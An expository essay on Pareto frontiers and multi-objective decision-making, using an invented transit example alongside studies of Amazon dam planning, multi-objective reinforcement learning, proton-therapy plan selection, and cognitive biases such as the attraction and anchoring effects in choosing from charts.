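Among the transit plans, A to E form the first rank and F the second. If the population had room for only four plans, the search would discard F first and then C, because C's neighbors, B and D, are closer together than those of any other plan in the middle. An evolutionary search can find C because it uses no weights, but it can also discard C if the population is too small.

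The method needs only a way to compute the objectives, so it works with complicated simulations that other methods can't handle. But the options it returns are non-dominated only among those the search generated, and users can't tell from the output whether a better one is missing.

### When an option is a policy

Some options are policies, or rules for choosing an action in every situation, such as how much water to release from a reservoir given its level and the season. Multi-objective reinforcement learning produces these policies by trial and error, with a separate reward for each objective. A common approach is to train a policy for each of many weightings of the objectives. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the convex coverage set as the results that are best for some weighting, and notes that this set is only part of the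 Pareto frontier. Researchers have also applied evolutionary algorithms to policies, as in *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (2025).

With policies, though, the options that weighted sums miss may not be worth having. Suppose B, C and D were ways of running a bus network, and the operator could draw one at random each morning. Using B on three days out of eight and D on the other five costs £3.1 billion on average, the same as C, and the mean journey takes 36 minutes instead of 40. In general, if $R(\pi)$ is the list of expected results of policy $\pi$, then choosing $\pi$ with probability $p$ and $\pi'$ otherwise gives

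$$p\,R(\pi) + (1-p)\,R(\pi'),$$

as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves. Mixing fills in the straight line between any two policies, so the set of achievable averages has no dents. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) establishes this convexity for a broad class of problems with several payoffs. Once the operator allows mixtures, C is dominated and should come off the list. For construction plans C should stay, because nobody can build three-eighths of one metro line and five-eighths of another.

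The argument assumes that people care about averages. Suppose a doctor can choose among three treatments, each scored on curing the disease and on avoiding side effects. The first scores 9 and 1, the second 1 and 9, and the third 4 and 4. A patient wants both, and values a treatment at the product of its scores. Tossing a coin between the first two gives average scores of 5 and 5, with a product of 25, compared with 16 for the third. But each patient gets either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, with a product of 9, and would have been better off with the third treatment. *AETDICE* (2026) works through a planning problem with the same three totals, on a logarithmic scale.

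A Pareto frontier of average outcomes would leave out the third treatment, because 5 and 5 dominates 4 and 4. The two ways of valuing a policy are

$$u(\mathbb{E}[R]) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(R)],$$

where $u$ is the value that a person puts on a set of results. The first applies $u$ to the average and the second averages the values of the individual outcomes. Hayes and colleagues point out that the distinction makes no difference when $u$ is a weighted sum. Otherwise it can matter a great deal. Roijers and colleagues recommend the second for medical treatment, since each patient goes through it only once. Averages are reasonable when the same people experience a policy many times and its effects add up, as commuters do with a bus timetable. When they don't add up, decision-makers need to see the range of possible outcomes, and the computer has to compare whole probability distributions.

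### Approximate frontiers with a guarantee

An exact frontier can have exponentially many options, so in large problems the computer may have to leave some out. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, made precise what a good approximation is. In terms of objectives to be minimized, a set $S$ is an ε-approximate frontier if for every feasible option $y$ it contains some $x$ with

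$$f_i(x) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, f_i(y) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the limits in the epsilon-constraint method. With a tolerance of 10 percent, plans A, B and D are enough for the transit example. B can replace C because it is cheaper and only 2.5 percent slower, and D can replace E.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that a fairly short approximate frontier always exists. They divide the range of each objective into bands whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end. The bands divide the space of possible results into boxes, and one frontier option from each occupied box is enough to approximate the whole frontier. An objective that runs from 1 to 1,000 has 73 bands at a tolerance of 10 percent. Two such objectives make 5,329 boxes, and six make about 150 billion.

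Even when a short list exists, it may be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that a computer can construct one efficiently if and only if it can efficiently solve a simpler problem. Given a target for every objective, it must either produce an option that meets all the targets or establish that no option beats them all by a factor of 1 + ε. A computer can do this efficiently when the options are routes through a network, but not for every problem.

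The guarantee also covers only the listed objectives. B replaces C because their costs and times are similar, even though B demolishes 260 more homes, because home demolitions are not a listed objective. An approximation therefore discards, by design, the near misses that are useful when an objective is missing from the list.

### Dams in the Amazon

Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier*, applied these ideas to 467 dams in the Amazon basin. Their method follows the river's branches downstream from the headwaters, computing the non-dominated combinations of dams for each tributary. Where two tributaries meet, it combines their lists, considers building or omitting the dams that separate them from the river below, and discards every combination that another dominates. Discarding these is safe because replacing a dominated plan for one tributary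 with the plan that dominates it can't make the whole basin worse. To save time, the method can also round values as it goes, which lets it discard more combinations while staying within a chosen tolerance.

| Objectives | Method | Tolerance | Time | Plans found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, river connectivity | River method | none (exact) | 4.8 hours | 38,459 |
| The same plus earthquake risk | River method | 10% | 1.7 hours | 19,955 |
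| The same plus earthquake risk | River method | 20% | 3 minutes | 3,521 |
| The same plus earthquake risk | River method | 25% | 1 minute | 1,976 |
| The same plus earthquake risk | One plan per box | 10% | 17 seconds | 257 |

Wu and colleagues also ran NSGA-II. It was about as accurate as the river method with a 10 percent tolerance, but took longer. So heuristic search can do well on this problem, though we know this only because the exact frontier was available for comparison.

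In a later study, Flecker and colleagues compared existing dams with the frontier for all 509 sites and found that coordinated planning could have produced up to four times as much hydropower with no greater loss of river connectivity. Computing the frontier can therefore reveal waste that no weighting of energy against fish migration could justify.

The guarantee weakens quickly as people add objectives. In *Efficiently Approximating High-Dimensional Pareto Frontiers for Tree-Structured Networks Using Expansion and Compression*, Bai, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the river method on the whole basin with six objectives: energy, connectivity, sediment, biodiversity, river flow and greenhouse gases. The run took more than ten days, even with a tolerance of 125 percent. By their definition, a tolerance of ε guarantees that for each frontier plan, some plan on the list achieves at least 1 − ε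 of its value on every objective, so a tolerance above 100 percent guarantees nothing.

They got better results by giving up the guarantee. They computed many frontiers with fewer objectives, leaving some out or merging several into a weighted sum, and pooled the plans. To compare the methods, they divided the results into boxes 1 percent wide and counted the boxes that no other occupied box dominated. The pooled plans occupied 12,044 of these, and the plans from the ten-day run occupied none. Grimson, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Pareto Optimization for Tree Structures with Affine Transformations*, have since sped up the guaranteed method, in some cases more than tenfold.

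### Settings that decision-makers rarely see

To merge objectives, Bai and colleagues had to choose weights, a choice they call vital to performance. They rescaled the objectives and treated them as equally important. This is a reasonable default, but it means that weights helped determine which plans reached a list meant to let people do the weighing. Merging can also miss non-dominated plans where the frontier is not convex, as weighted sums do. This is a practical concern in the Amazon, where the exact frontier of energy and connectivity that Bai and colleagues computed for the Tapajós sub-basin is not convex.

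Scaling alone can change which plan a method picks. Suppose a seventh invented plan, G, costs £6 billion and takes 45 minutes. Nobody would build it, because D is cheaper and faster. But if the software rescales cost using all seven plans, a difference of £1 billion counts for less than before. The larger of D's two shortfalls drops to 0.35 while C's stays at 0.53, so the equal-weight Chebyshev method now picks D. The usual protection is to measure the ranges on the frontier only, which is awkward when the computer hasn't found the frontier yet.

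A coarse search can also miss options. If the engineers cap cost at £2 billion, £2.5 billion, £3 billion and so on, they will never find C, which is the best option only when the cap is at least £3.1 billion and below £3.4 billion. The available computing time often determines how fine the search is. Bai and colleagues adjusted the tolerance until each of their smaller runs finished within 80 hours. For the whole Amazon, that meant a tolerance of 50 percent with three objectives and 200 percent with four.

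Applying a limit after computing the frontier, rather than during the search, can remove an acceptable option. Suppose the council will accept at most 100 demolished homes, which leaves only C and F. If the computer applies the limit during the search, it returns both, since C is cheaper and F is faster. If it first computes the frontier of cost and time, D eliminates F. The limit then removes D, and only C remains. Grimson, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-aware Pareto Optimization for Tree-Structured Networks*, found this problem in planning for Colombia's Magdalena River, where feasible plans can disappear because plans outside the energy limits dominate them.

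The area under study also affects which options are optimal. Flecker and colleagues looked at energy and sediment for 144 proposed dams on the Tapajós. When they optimized for that sub-basin alone, 70 of the dams appeared in at least half of the optimal portfolios. When they optimized for the whole Amazon, 142 did, because the Tapajós carries little sediment and its dams compare well with those on muddier rivers.

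Finally, somebody has to decide how to treat uncertainty. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) shows that the choice between valuing the average outcome and averaging the values of the possible outcomes also arises outside reinforcement learning. Osika and colleagues distinguish quantities for which past observations supply probabilities, such as next year's rainfall, from quantities for which nobody has usable probabilities. For the second kind, analysts test plans on a set of scenarios, and a plan on the frontier for one set may be dominated for another.

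## What happens when there are many objectives

Including an objective when in doubt keeps good plans from being discarded, but it also adds options to the frontier. The Colorado water managers ended up with 11 objectives and the Seagate executives with 39. With that many objectives, one option seldom dominates another, so the frontier may contain nearly every option the computer started with.

### How fast the frontier grows

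Each extra objective is one more on which an option can be worse than another, and so fail to dominate it. Suppose that there are no ties and that the objectives are independent, meaning that an option's rank on one gives no information about its rank on the others. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that the probability that one of two options dominates the other is then $1/2^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of objectives. This probability is one in two with two objectives and one in 512 with ten.

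The same assumptions give the average size of the frontier, $E(n,d)$, for $n$ random options. Sort the options from best to worst on the last objective. Only the options ahead of the $i$-th one can dominate it. So it is on the frontier exactly when none of them beats it on all of the other $d-1$ objectives, or in other words when it belongs to the frontier of the first $i$ options for those $d-1$ objectives. That smaller frontier has $E(i,d-1)$ members on average, and each of the $i$ options is equally likely to be one of them. The $i$-th option therefore survives with probability $E(i,d-1)/i$, and adding these up gives

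$$E(n,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E(i,d-1)}{i}, \qquad E(n,1) = 1.$$

In *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011) write the same quantity as one nested sum and give the approximation $(\ln n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$, which mathematicians have known since the 1960s.

| Objectives | Average frontier among 1,000 options | Approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
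| 3 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 157 | 95 |
| 10 | 765 | 99 |

With two objectives, removing dominated options leaves a person seven to read, but with ten objectives it removes less than a quarter of the options. The approximation is far too low with ten objectives because it holds for a fixed number of objectives and a very large number of options. Hwang and colleagues note that the frontier becomes comparable in size to the whole set once $d$ is near $\ln n$, which is only 6.9 for 1,000 options.

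Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, found that filtering out dominated options stops removing any at about $2.885 \ln n$ objectives, where $n$ is the number of options. For 1,000 options, that is about 20 objectives. Counting pairs shows roughly why. There are $n(n-1)$ ways to pick one option and then another, and with $d$ objectives the first dominates the second with probability $1/2^d$. For 1,000 options and 20 objectives, this gives an average of 0.95 cases of dominance, so discarding every dominated option would leave a decision-maker with about 999 of the 1,000.

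Problems with more structure behave similarly. Allmendinger and colleagues generated 30 random problems for each number of objectives. Each option was a combination of ten yes-or-no choices, so there were 1,024 options, and an option's score on each objective was the average of randomly drawn contributions from those choices. Fewer than 5 percent of the options were on the frontier with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with 20.

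### When objectives agree or conflict

Real objectives are rarely independent. If they tend to agree, an option that does well on one probably does well on the others too, so it dominates more of the other options and fewer are left on the frontier. More options are on the frontier when objectives conflict. If two objectives were independent, an average of 2.45 out of six random plans would be on the frontier, but five of the invented transit plans are, because the faster plans mostly cost more.

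Hwang and colleagues give a formula for strong conflict, where all the objectives draw on one limited budget and an option may leave some of it unspent. With $n$ options and $d$ objectives, the frontier then has about $\Gamma(1/d)\,n^{1-1/d}$ members on average, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For 1,000 options, this is 56 members with two objectives and 268 with three, compared with 7 and 29 when the objectives are independent. This is a problem for the method because people turn to a frontier when their goals conflict.

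When options vary continuously, the frontier has infinitely many points even with two objectives, so analysts represent it with a finite sample. With $d$ objectives the frontier usually has $d-1$ dimensions, so the number of points needed grows in the same way as the number of runs in the epsilon-constraint method. Taking ten steps along each dimension requires ten points with two objectives and a billion with ten. If the amount of computing is fixed, each added objective makes the sample sparser.

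The search also gets harder. The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, described in the previous section, keeps the options in its population that no other option dominates. In random populations with 12 or more objectives, Allmendinger and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the options passed this test, whatever the population size. The algorithm then has little basis for choosing among them except how far apart they are. It also relies on combining parts of good options, but with more than 13 objectives, two options on the frontier had no more choices in common than two picked at random.

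*Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* gives this loss of discriminating power as one reason for collecting preferences first and returning a single plan. The arithmetic supports that concern. Collecting weights first also has a practical advantage, because the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Methods that ask people to compare every pair of objectives need 45 comparisons for ten objectives. But the weights people state for ten objectives are no more reliable than those they state for two, and probably less. Interactive methods, which a later section covers, avoid computing most of the frontier.

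### Why a looser rule can remove everything

If dominance is too strict, one could relax it by letting an option eliminate another when it is at least as good on, say, four out of five objectives and better on at least one of those four. Database researchers proposed this rule to shorten long frontiers.

The rule eliminates all six of the invented transit plans when the objectives are cost, journey time and demolished homes and the requirement is two out of three. F is faster than C and demolishes fewer homes. C is cheaper than D and demolishes fewer homes. D is cheaper and faster than F. These three plans eliminate one another in a circle, and A, B and E each lose to at least one of them. Ordinary dominance can't produce such circles, because if one plan dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first dominates the third.

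Hwang and colleagues proved that this is the normal outcome for large random sets. With a fixed number of objectives, the average number of survivors tends to zero as the number of options grows, even if the rule waives only one objective. This holds for both independent objectives and the shared budget. Relaxed dominance may still work in small problems, but an analyst can't count on it to leave a list of convenient length.

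### Dropping and merging objectives

A safer approach is to look for redundant objectives, which can be removed without changing the frontier. None of the three transit objectives is redundant. Without cost, only D, E and F remain on the frontier. Without journey time, only A, C and F remain, and without homes, all except F remain.

Dropping one of two objectives because they rise and fall together can hide plans that break the pattern. Bigger schemes tend to cost more and clear more land, and across the six plans, cost and demolitions have a correlation of 0.48. An analyst who dropped demolitions for that reason would lose F, which runs against the trend. A higher correlation would make such exceptions rarer, but they are often the plans that people would most like to know about. An analyst who leaves an objective out of the search can at least print its values beside each plan. A council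 looking at D would then see the 350 homes, though it still would not see F.

Merging several objectives into one score, as Bai and colleagues did for the Amazon dams, also leaves fewer options on the frontier, but someone has to set the weights before the decision-maker sees the frontier.

### Knees and extreme regions

Another approach is to keep all the objectives and direct people to the most promising part of the frontier, such as a knee, where a small gain on one objective starts to require a large loss on another. In the invented example, each minute saved costs £100 million between B and D but £550 million between D and E. D is therefore a knee, and many people would look at it first.

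To make this precise, rescale both objectives to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), as in the Chebyshev method.

| Plan (invented) | Cost, rescaled | Journey time, rescaled | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) uses a definition of the knee based on distance from the straight line through the options that are best on each single objective, here A and E. The knee is the option furthest from this line on the better side. Every point on the line has a sum of 1, so the knee is the plan with the lowest sum, D.

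The knee is therefore also the option with the best weighted sum, using weights that depend on the two ends of the frontier. Here the weights make one minute equivalent to £147 million, a figure nobody on the council chose. It is the £2.5 billion difference in cost between A and E divided by 17 minutes.

The ends of a frontier are often its least useful part, since the last small gain on one objective can require a huge sacrifice on another. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp exclude these regions by capping the rate of exchange. An option $x$ stays only if, for every option $y$ that beats it on some objective $i$, there is an objective $j$ on which $x$ is better and

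$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(y)}{f_j(y) - f_j(x)} \le L.$$

Switching from E to D saves 0.44 of the cost range and adds 0.12 of the journey-time range, a ratio of 3.7. This is above $L = 3$, so E is too extreme. The computer can find the replacement without computing the whole frontier, by minimizing three times the rescaled journey time plus the rescaled cost instead of journey time alone. E scores 1.00 and D scores 0.91, so D becomes the new fast end. The method takes at most two weighted-sum runs for each objective, one to find the ordinary extreme and set the scale, and one to find its replacement.

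Replacing the end also moves the knee. The line now runs from A to D, and the only plan on its better side is B. The council's attention shifts to a plan that is £800 million cheaper and eight minutes slower, although none of the plans has changed. In the example, $L = 3$ means that nobody would pay more than about £440 million to save a minute. Most councils would probably accept that, but it is still a judgment about the tradeoff, and the analyst makes it before the council has seen the options. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp are partly concerned with systems that must act in real time, with no person available to choose. A sensible automatic cutoff is easier to justify in those systems.

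### Three ways to choose a short list

A knee gives people one place to look. For people to compare several options, the computer has to select a subset of the frontier. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* examines three measures for selecting one. Let $P$ be the frontier and $S$ a list of $k$ options from it. Let $x_i$ be the rescaled value of option $x$ on objective $i$, where lower values are better. The distance between two options is the sum of their absolute differences over all the objectives.

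Uniformity is the smallest distance between any two options on the list, and the computer makes it as large as possible:

$$U(S) = \min_{x, y \in S,\; x \ne y} \; \sum_i |x_i - y_i|.$$

This avoids wasting places on near-duplicates. Coverage starts from the options left off the list. It takes the distance from each of them to the nearest listed option, and the computer makes the largest of these distances as small as possible:

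$$C(S) = \max_{a \in P} \; \min_{s \in S} \; \sum_i |a_i - s_i|.$$

Directed coverage, which the paper introduces, counts only the objectives on which the listed option is worse than the missing one:

$$D(S) = \max_{a \in P} \; \min_{s \in S} \; \sum_i \max(s_i - a_i,\, 0).$$

A person who sees $s$ instead of $a$ loses nothing where $s$ is better. The computer again looks for the lowest value.

For a list of two transit plans, with cost and journey time as the objectives, the leading candidates score as follows.

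| Plans shown (invented) | Uniformity (higher is better) | Coverage (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and E | **2.00** | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| A and D | 1.44 | **0.65** | 0.32 |
| B and D | 0.79 | **0.65** | **0.24** |
| B and E | 1.35 | **0.65** | 0.44 |

Uniformity selects the two extreme plans, and directed coverage selects the two in the middle. Three pairs tie on coverage, so the pair selected would depend on how the software breaks ties.

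Suppose the council places the same value on every minute saved. Given the whole frontier, it would choose A if a minute is worth less than £86 million, B up to £100 million, D up to £550 million, and E above that. A council that sees only A and E can get its preferred plan only if it values a minute at less than £86 million or more than £550 million. At £120 million, it would pick A, and its passengers would travel 15 minutes longer than under D, its choice from the full list. A council that sees only B and D gets its preferred plan at any valuation between £86 million and £550 million, but one that cares mainly about cost doesn't learn that A is £600 million cheaper than B.

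Allowing a third plan on the shortlist doesn't make the measures agree. Uniformity and coverage then both select A, C and E, while directed coverage selects A, B and D. If the city counts demolished homes as a third objective, the best pair under directed coverage changes from B and D to A and F. The rule for shortening the list can therefore determine which plan gets built, and the people who make the final choice may not know that a rule was used.

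### What each measure guarantees

One way to choose between the measures is to decide which properties a short list should have. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* borrows this method from voting theory, treating the options as candidates and the objectives as voters. It proposes five properties, called axioms, and checks each measure against them.

| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
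| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity: improving a listed option does not remove it | no | no | yes |
| Split-proofness: replacing an option with two almost identical ones does not put both on the list or otherwise change it | yes | no | no |
| Extremism monotonicity: making a listed option that is already the most extreme on some objective more extreme on it does not remove it | yes | no | no |
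| Standout consistency: the list always includes an option with a clear overall lead | no | no | yes |
| Outlier consistency: a list of two or more always includes an option far from all the others | no | yes | no |

Failures of monotonicity are the most awkward to explain to a decision-maker. In one counterexample, three options have the scores (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 1), with higher scores better this time. Under uniformity, the first and third options form a best list of two. If the third option's second score improves from −2 to 0, the option moves closer to the other two and drops off the list. An engineer who fixed a design's main weakness could therefore cause the design to disappear from the client's list. Directed coverage rules this out, because an improved option covers the others at least as well as before and is harder for them to cover.

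Standout consistency depends on an option's total lead over another, which is the sum of its leads on the objectives where it is ahead. An option stands out if its smallest total lead over any rival is larger than the largest total lead any rival has over it. If the options are (0, 1) and (2, 0) and only one can be shown, the second stands out because it leads by 2 on the first objective and trails by 1 on the second. Coverage and uniformity are the same whichever option is shown, because they depend on the distance between the options and not on which is better overall.

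Directed coverage has the opposite weakness. It can omit an option that is very bad on one objective and only slightly ahead on another, even if nothing else on the frontier resembles it. This is sensible if the scores capture everything that matters, but if an objective might be missing, the unusual option is worth seeing for the reasons Brill gave for looking at dominated plans. Coverage guarantees it a place on any list of two or more, provided it is further from every other option than any two of the others are from each other.

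However, a list chosen for coverage can show a person two options that look the same. Suppose four options lie at the corners of a square and two nearly identical ones lie on either side of its center, in a problem with enough objectives that none dominates another. The best list of two consists of the two central options, since each is slightly closer to the corners on its own side.

No measure satisfies more than two of the five axioms. The paper treats monotonicity and split-proofness as broadly desirable, and the other three as desirable or not depending on what the list is for. I think monotonicity matters most when people will act on the list, which favors directed coverage, while uniformity is better for showing how wide the range of possibilities is.

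### Finding the best list

With two objectives, a computer can find the best list quickly under any of the three measures, because the options on a frontier have a natural order, from cheapest and slowest to most expensive and fastest. The computer can build the list by working along this order and reusing the best shorter lists.

With three objectives there is no such order, and the paper proves that all three problems become NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP. The proofs turn logical puzzles into sets of non-dominated options, arranged so that a good enough list exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem is easier when every objective is a yes-or-no verdict and the number of objectives is fixed. Three such objectives allow at most eight different results, so a computer can try every combination.

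Moderately long lists can still be shortened, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In the paper's experiments, standard optimization software found exact best lists for frontiers of up to 200 options. Six of the 19 problems had longer frontiers, and for those the experimenters kept 200 options at random. This was reasonable for comparing measures, but in practice a random cut could delete the option somebody wanted.

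Of the 19 problems, six were mathematical tests with two objectives, seven were mathematical tests with three, and six came from simulated robots with two objectives. The lists contained 5, 10 or 25 percent of the frontier. On average, lists selected for uniformity or coverage had directed-coverage values between 1.5 and 2.5 times the best possible. The mismatch was greater for lists selected for directed coverage, which had coverage values between 2.8 and 4.8 times the best on the robot problems. So a list selected for one measure can do poorly on another, on realistic frontiers as well as in small constructed examples.

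The lists differed much less in the average quality of their options. Measured by the sum of each option's scores, directed coverage did best on the two-objective problems, usually by a few percent, but had no consistent advantage with three objectives. Longer lists improved all the measures, but the gains shrank quickly as the lists grew. Nobody chose from these lists, so we can't tell from the experiments which measure leads people to better decisions.

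### Compressing 210 proton-therapy plans to four

Medical planning shows how several of these remedies work together. Proton therapy treats tumors with particles that release most of their energy at a controllable depth. A planner must give the tumor its full dose while sparing the organs around it, and head and neck tumors have many organs nearby. In *A Decision-Support Framework for Structuring and Reducing Large Multi-Objective Solution Sets*, Cassimiro, Jones and colleagues propose a method for reducing a large collection of plans to three or four. They tested it on 20 cases from a public benchmark.

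The method has four stages:

1. The computer finds 11 plans by shifting gradually between two goals: minimizing a weighted sum of all the shortfalls, and minimizing the worst one. It then makes 199 more runs with weights up to 50 percent higher or lower.
2. It gives each plan separate scores for the tumor, for critical organs such as the spinal cord, and for other healthy tissue, plus a fourth score for how stable the plan is when the weights change.
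3. It discards plans that break clinical limits, and then plans that others dominate on the scores.
4. It groups similar plans into families and shows the doctor the most typical plan from each.

The typical case started with 210 plans. A median of 41.5 were clinically acceptable, four of those were non-dominated, and the doctor would see four. For the first patient, 192 of 210 plans were acceptable, 14 were non-dominated, and grouping reduced these to four. Generating the plans took about 46 hours of computing per patient, and everything after that took less than four seconds.

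In the typical case, dominance had already reduced the list to four plans, so grouping could shorten it very little. Dominance removed so many plans only because the method had first merged the objectives into a few summary scores. The model that generates the plans has separate terms for underdosing the tumor, overdosing it, and the doses to individual organs. A plan that minimizes a weighted sum of these terms, with positive weights, can't be dominated on them. Nearly all of the 178 plans that dominance removed for the first patient must therefore have been removed because the computer compared the summary scores instead. The score for healthy tissue covers the larynx, the mouth and the salivary glands. A plan with a lower dose to the larynx and a higher dose to a salivary gland can lose to another plan on this score, even if a singer would have preferred it.

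The four plans for the first patient are also less varied than they sound. Cassimiro and colleagues call them aggressive, balanced, robust and conservative, and compare each with a conventional plan on seven dose measures. The aggressive and robust plans have identical results on all seven, and so do the balanced and conservative ones. The plans in each pair differ only in how stable they are when the weights change. The doctor therefore has only two dose options, and they are similar. The average dose to the larynx is 59.4 percent lower than in the conventional plan under one and 60.0 percent lower under the other. The widest gap is in the maximum dose to the brainstem, which falls by 16 or 21 percent.

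All four plans improved on the conventional one by every dose measure, so the long search was worthwhile for this patient whichever plan the doctor picked. There is less support for the claim that the method loses no relevant information about the tradeoffs. Cassimiro and colleagues did not ask doctors to choose from the short lists, or compare those choices with what the doctors would have picked from all the acceptable plans. The model also leaves out errors in the patient's position and in how far the protons travel, either of which could change which plans a doctor should see.

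## How people choose from the options they are shown

A person can compare six transit plans in a small table, but 50 plans with eight objectives make 400 numbers, so software usually draws a chart. Experiments have found that people's choices can depend on which other options are shown and which one they see first, even when they have read all the numbers correctly.

### What the common charts make visible

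A scatter plot shows each plan as a point, with one objective on each axis. On a plot of cost against journey time, a council can see at once that D dominates F and that the frontier flattens after D. But this plot leaves out demolished homes. A third axis could show them, but the tool presented in *ParetoLens* (2025) mostly keeps to two dimensions because visualization research suggests that depth usually adds distortion and mental effort without conveying much more information.

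Another solution is to draw a scatter plot for every pair of objectives. Three objectives need three plots and ten need 45, and Osika and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to follow a group of plans from one plot to the next. Some software instead compresses many objectives into a two- or three-dimensional map, but this usually distorts the distances between plans, so people can't read tradeoffs from it.

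A parallel coordinates plot shows all the objectives in one picture, with a vertical axis for each objective and a line for each plan that crosses every axis at the plan's value. If many lines cross each other between two neighboring axes, plans that do well on one of those objectives tend to do badly on the other. Readers can see this pattern only between neighboring axes, and with ten objectives, any order of the axes puts just nine of the 45 pairs side by side. With hundreds of plans, the lines also become hard to tell apart.

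A heat map is a table with colors in place of numbers. People can quickly spot a plan's one terrible value, but they may struggle to judge how much worse one shade is than another. A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel and joins each plan's values into a closed shape. Two or three shapes are easy to compare, but their areas can mislead because they depend on the order of the axes. For example, a plan with full marks on two of four objectives and zero on the others forms a triangle if the two good axes are next to each other, but a line with no area if they are opposite.

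These last three charts often rescale every objective to fill the same length or range of colors. This can make a small difference look large, which might lead people to make the same mistake as Monat's car buyer, even if no one states a weight.

*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared all four kinds of chart while varying the number of options and objectives. Participants had to find the best option. They were faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. People who often used charts did better, so training may help. The results also suggested a limit to how many objectives people take into account, although the evidence on complexity was mixed. *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic,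 2018) proposes using speed to choose between charts with similar accuracy, which would favor heat maps here.

If there is such a ceiling, printing the values of a dropped objective beside each plan may not help much, because a council with many columns to compare may ignore the extra one. The experiment by Dy and colleagues also scored people against a correct answer. On a real frontier the best option depends on who is choosing, so the results are better evidence of how well people read charts than of whether they get what they want.

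### Dominated options that change the choice

Suppose a council is torn between plans B and D, and someone adds plan F, which is slower than D and costs more. Many experiments have found that adding an option like F makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, in this case D, even though the addition shouldn't affect the choice. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the added option a decoy. A decoy has to be worse in every way than one of the original options but not than the other. F qualifies because it is faster than B.

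Psychologists disagree about the cause. People may find D easier to justify when it clearly beats another plan, or seeing two fairly fast plans may make speed seem more important.

Most of these experiments used three options in a table of numbers. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, tested whether the effect also occurs with scatter plots. In their first experiment, 305 online workers chose between a cleaner gym and one with more varied machines, and some of them also saw a decoy. On the scatter plot, a decoy near the cleaner gym raised that gym's share by 18 percentage points, and a decoy near the more varied gym raised that gym's share by 3. In a table, the cleaner gym's share fell by 6 points with its decoy, and the more varied gym's share rose by 20 with its decoy. Each group had only about 50 people, so the individual figures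 are rough, but the combined results favor an attraction effect in both formats.

In the second experiment, 73 people each made 20 choices among lottery tickets that paid small amounts of real money. Each scatter plot showed about 20 tickets, but only two were non-dominated, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize. The researchers placed 10 to 20 dominated tickets, or decoys, near one of these in one task and near the other in a matching task. In 69 percent of the matching pairs, people chose the same kind of ticket both times. In 23 percent they switched to stay with the ticket near the decoys, and in 8 percent they switched the opposite way. The average shift toward the ticket near the decoys was 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 22.

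That average leaves out the 27 percent of workers who always took the ticket with the best chance of winning. If we count them as unaffected, the average falls to about 10 points. An earlier experiment by the same team, with many options, was inconclusive. A study of gambles by Frederick and colleagues found the decoy effect with tables but not when pie charts showed the probabilities. So there is decent evidence that decoys influence choices from scatter plots, but the effect is moderate and may depend on the chart.

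This is one reason to show people only the frontier, which removes every decoy. Dimara and colleagues suggest this, but warn that it assumes the software knows all the criteria people care about. If the city keeps near misses in case an objective is missing, F goes back on the list as a decoy for D. Some councillors might then ask about the homes, while others might just become more confident in D.

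In *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2018) tested two ways to reduce the attraction effect. Highlighting the non-dominated options only partly reduced it. Having people delete the dominated options from the plot themselves reduced it a lot. A council could therefore first look at the dominated options close to the frontier and ask what the model leaves out, then remove them from the plot before choosing.

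### The middle option and the first one

Removing dominated options doesn't remove every influence of this kind. Even when no option is dominated, people tend to avoid the extremes and choose something in the middle, which psychologists call the compromise effect. A council drawn to the middle would choose B from a list of A, B and D, but D from a list of B, D and E. Both lists contain B and D, so the third plan would reverse the council's preference between them. The measures for shortening a frontier select different subsets, so they could influence the choice in this way even when they leave the council's favorite on the list.

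The first option people see can also affect their choice. Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) had people solve a production scheduling problem with three objectives using two methods. One method started from a given solution and repeatedly offered directions in which to improve it, until the person wanted no further change. People's final choices depended on the starting solution. The other method let people explore freely, and the starting point had no statistically significant effect, though a real effect may have gone undetected. These results suggest that software should let people jump around the frontier instead of only moving step by step from a default.

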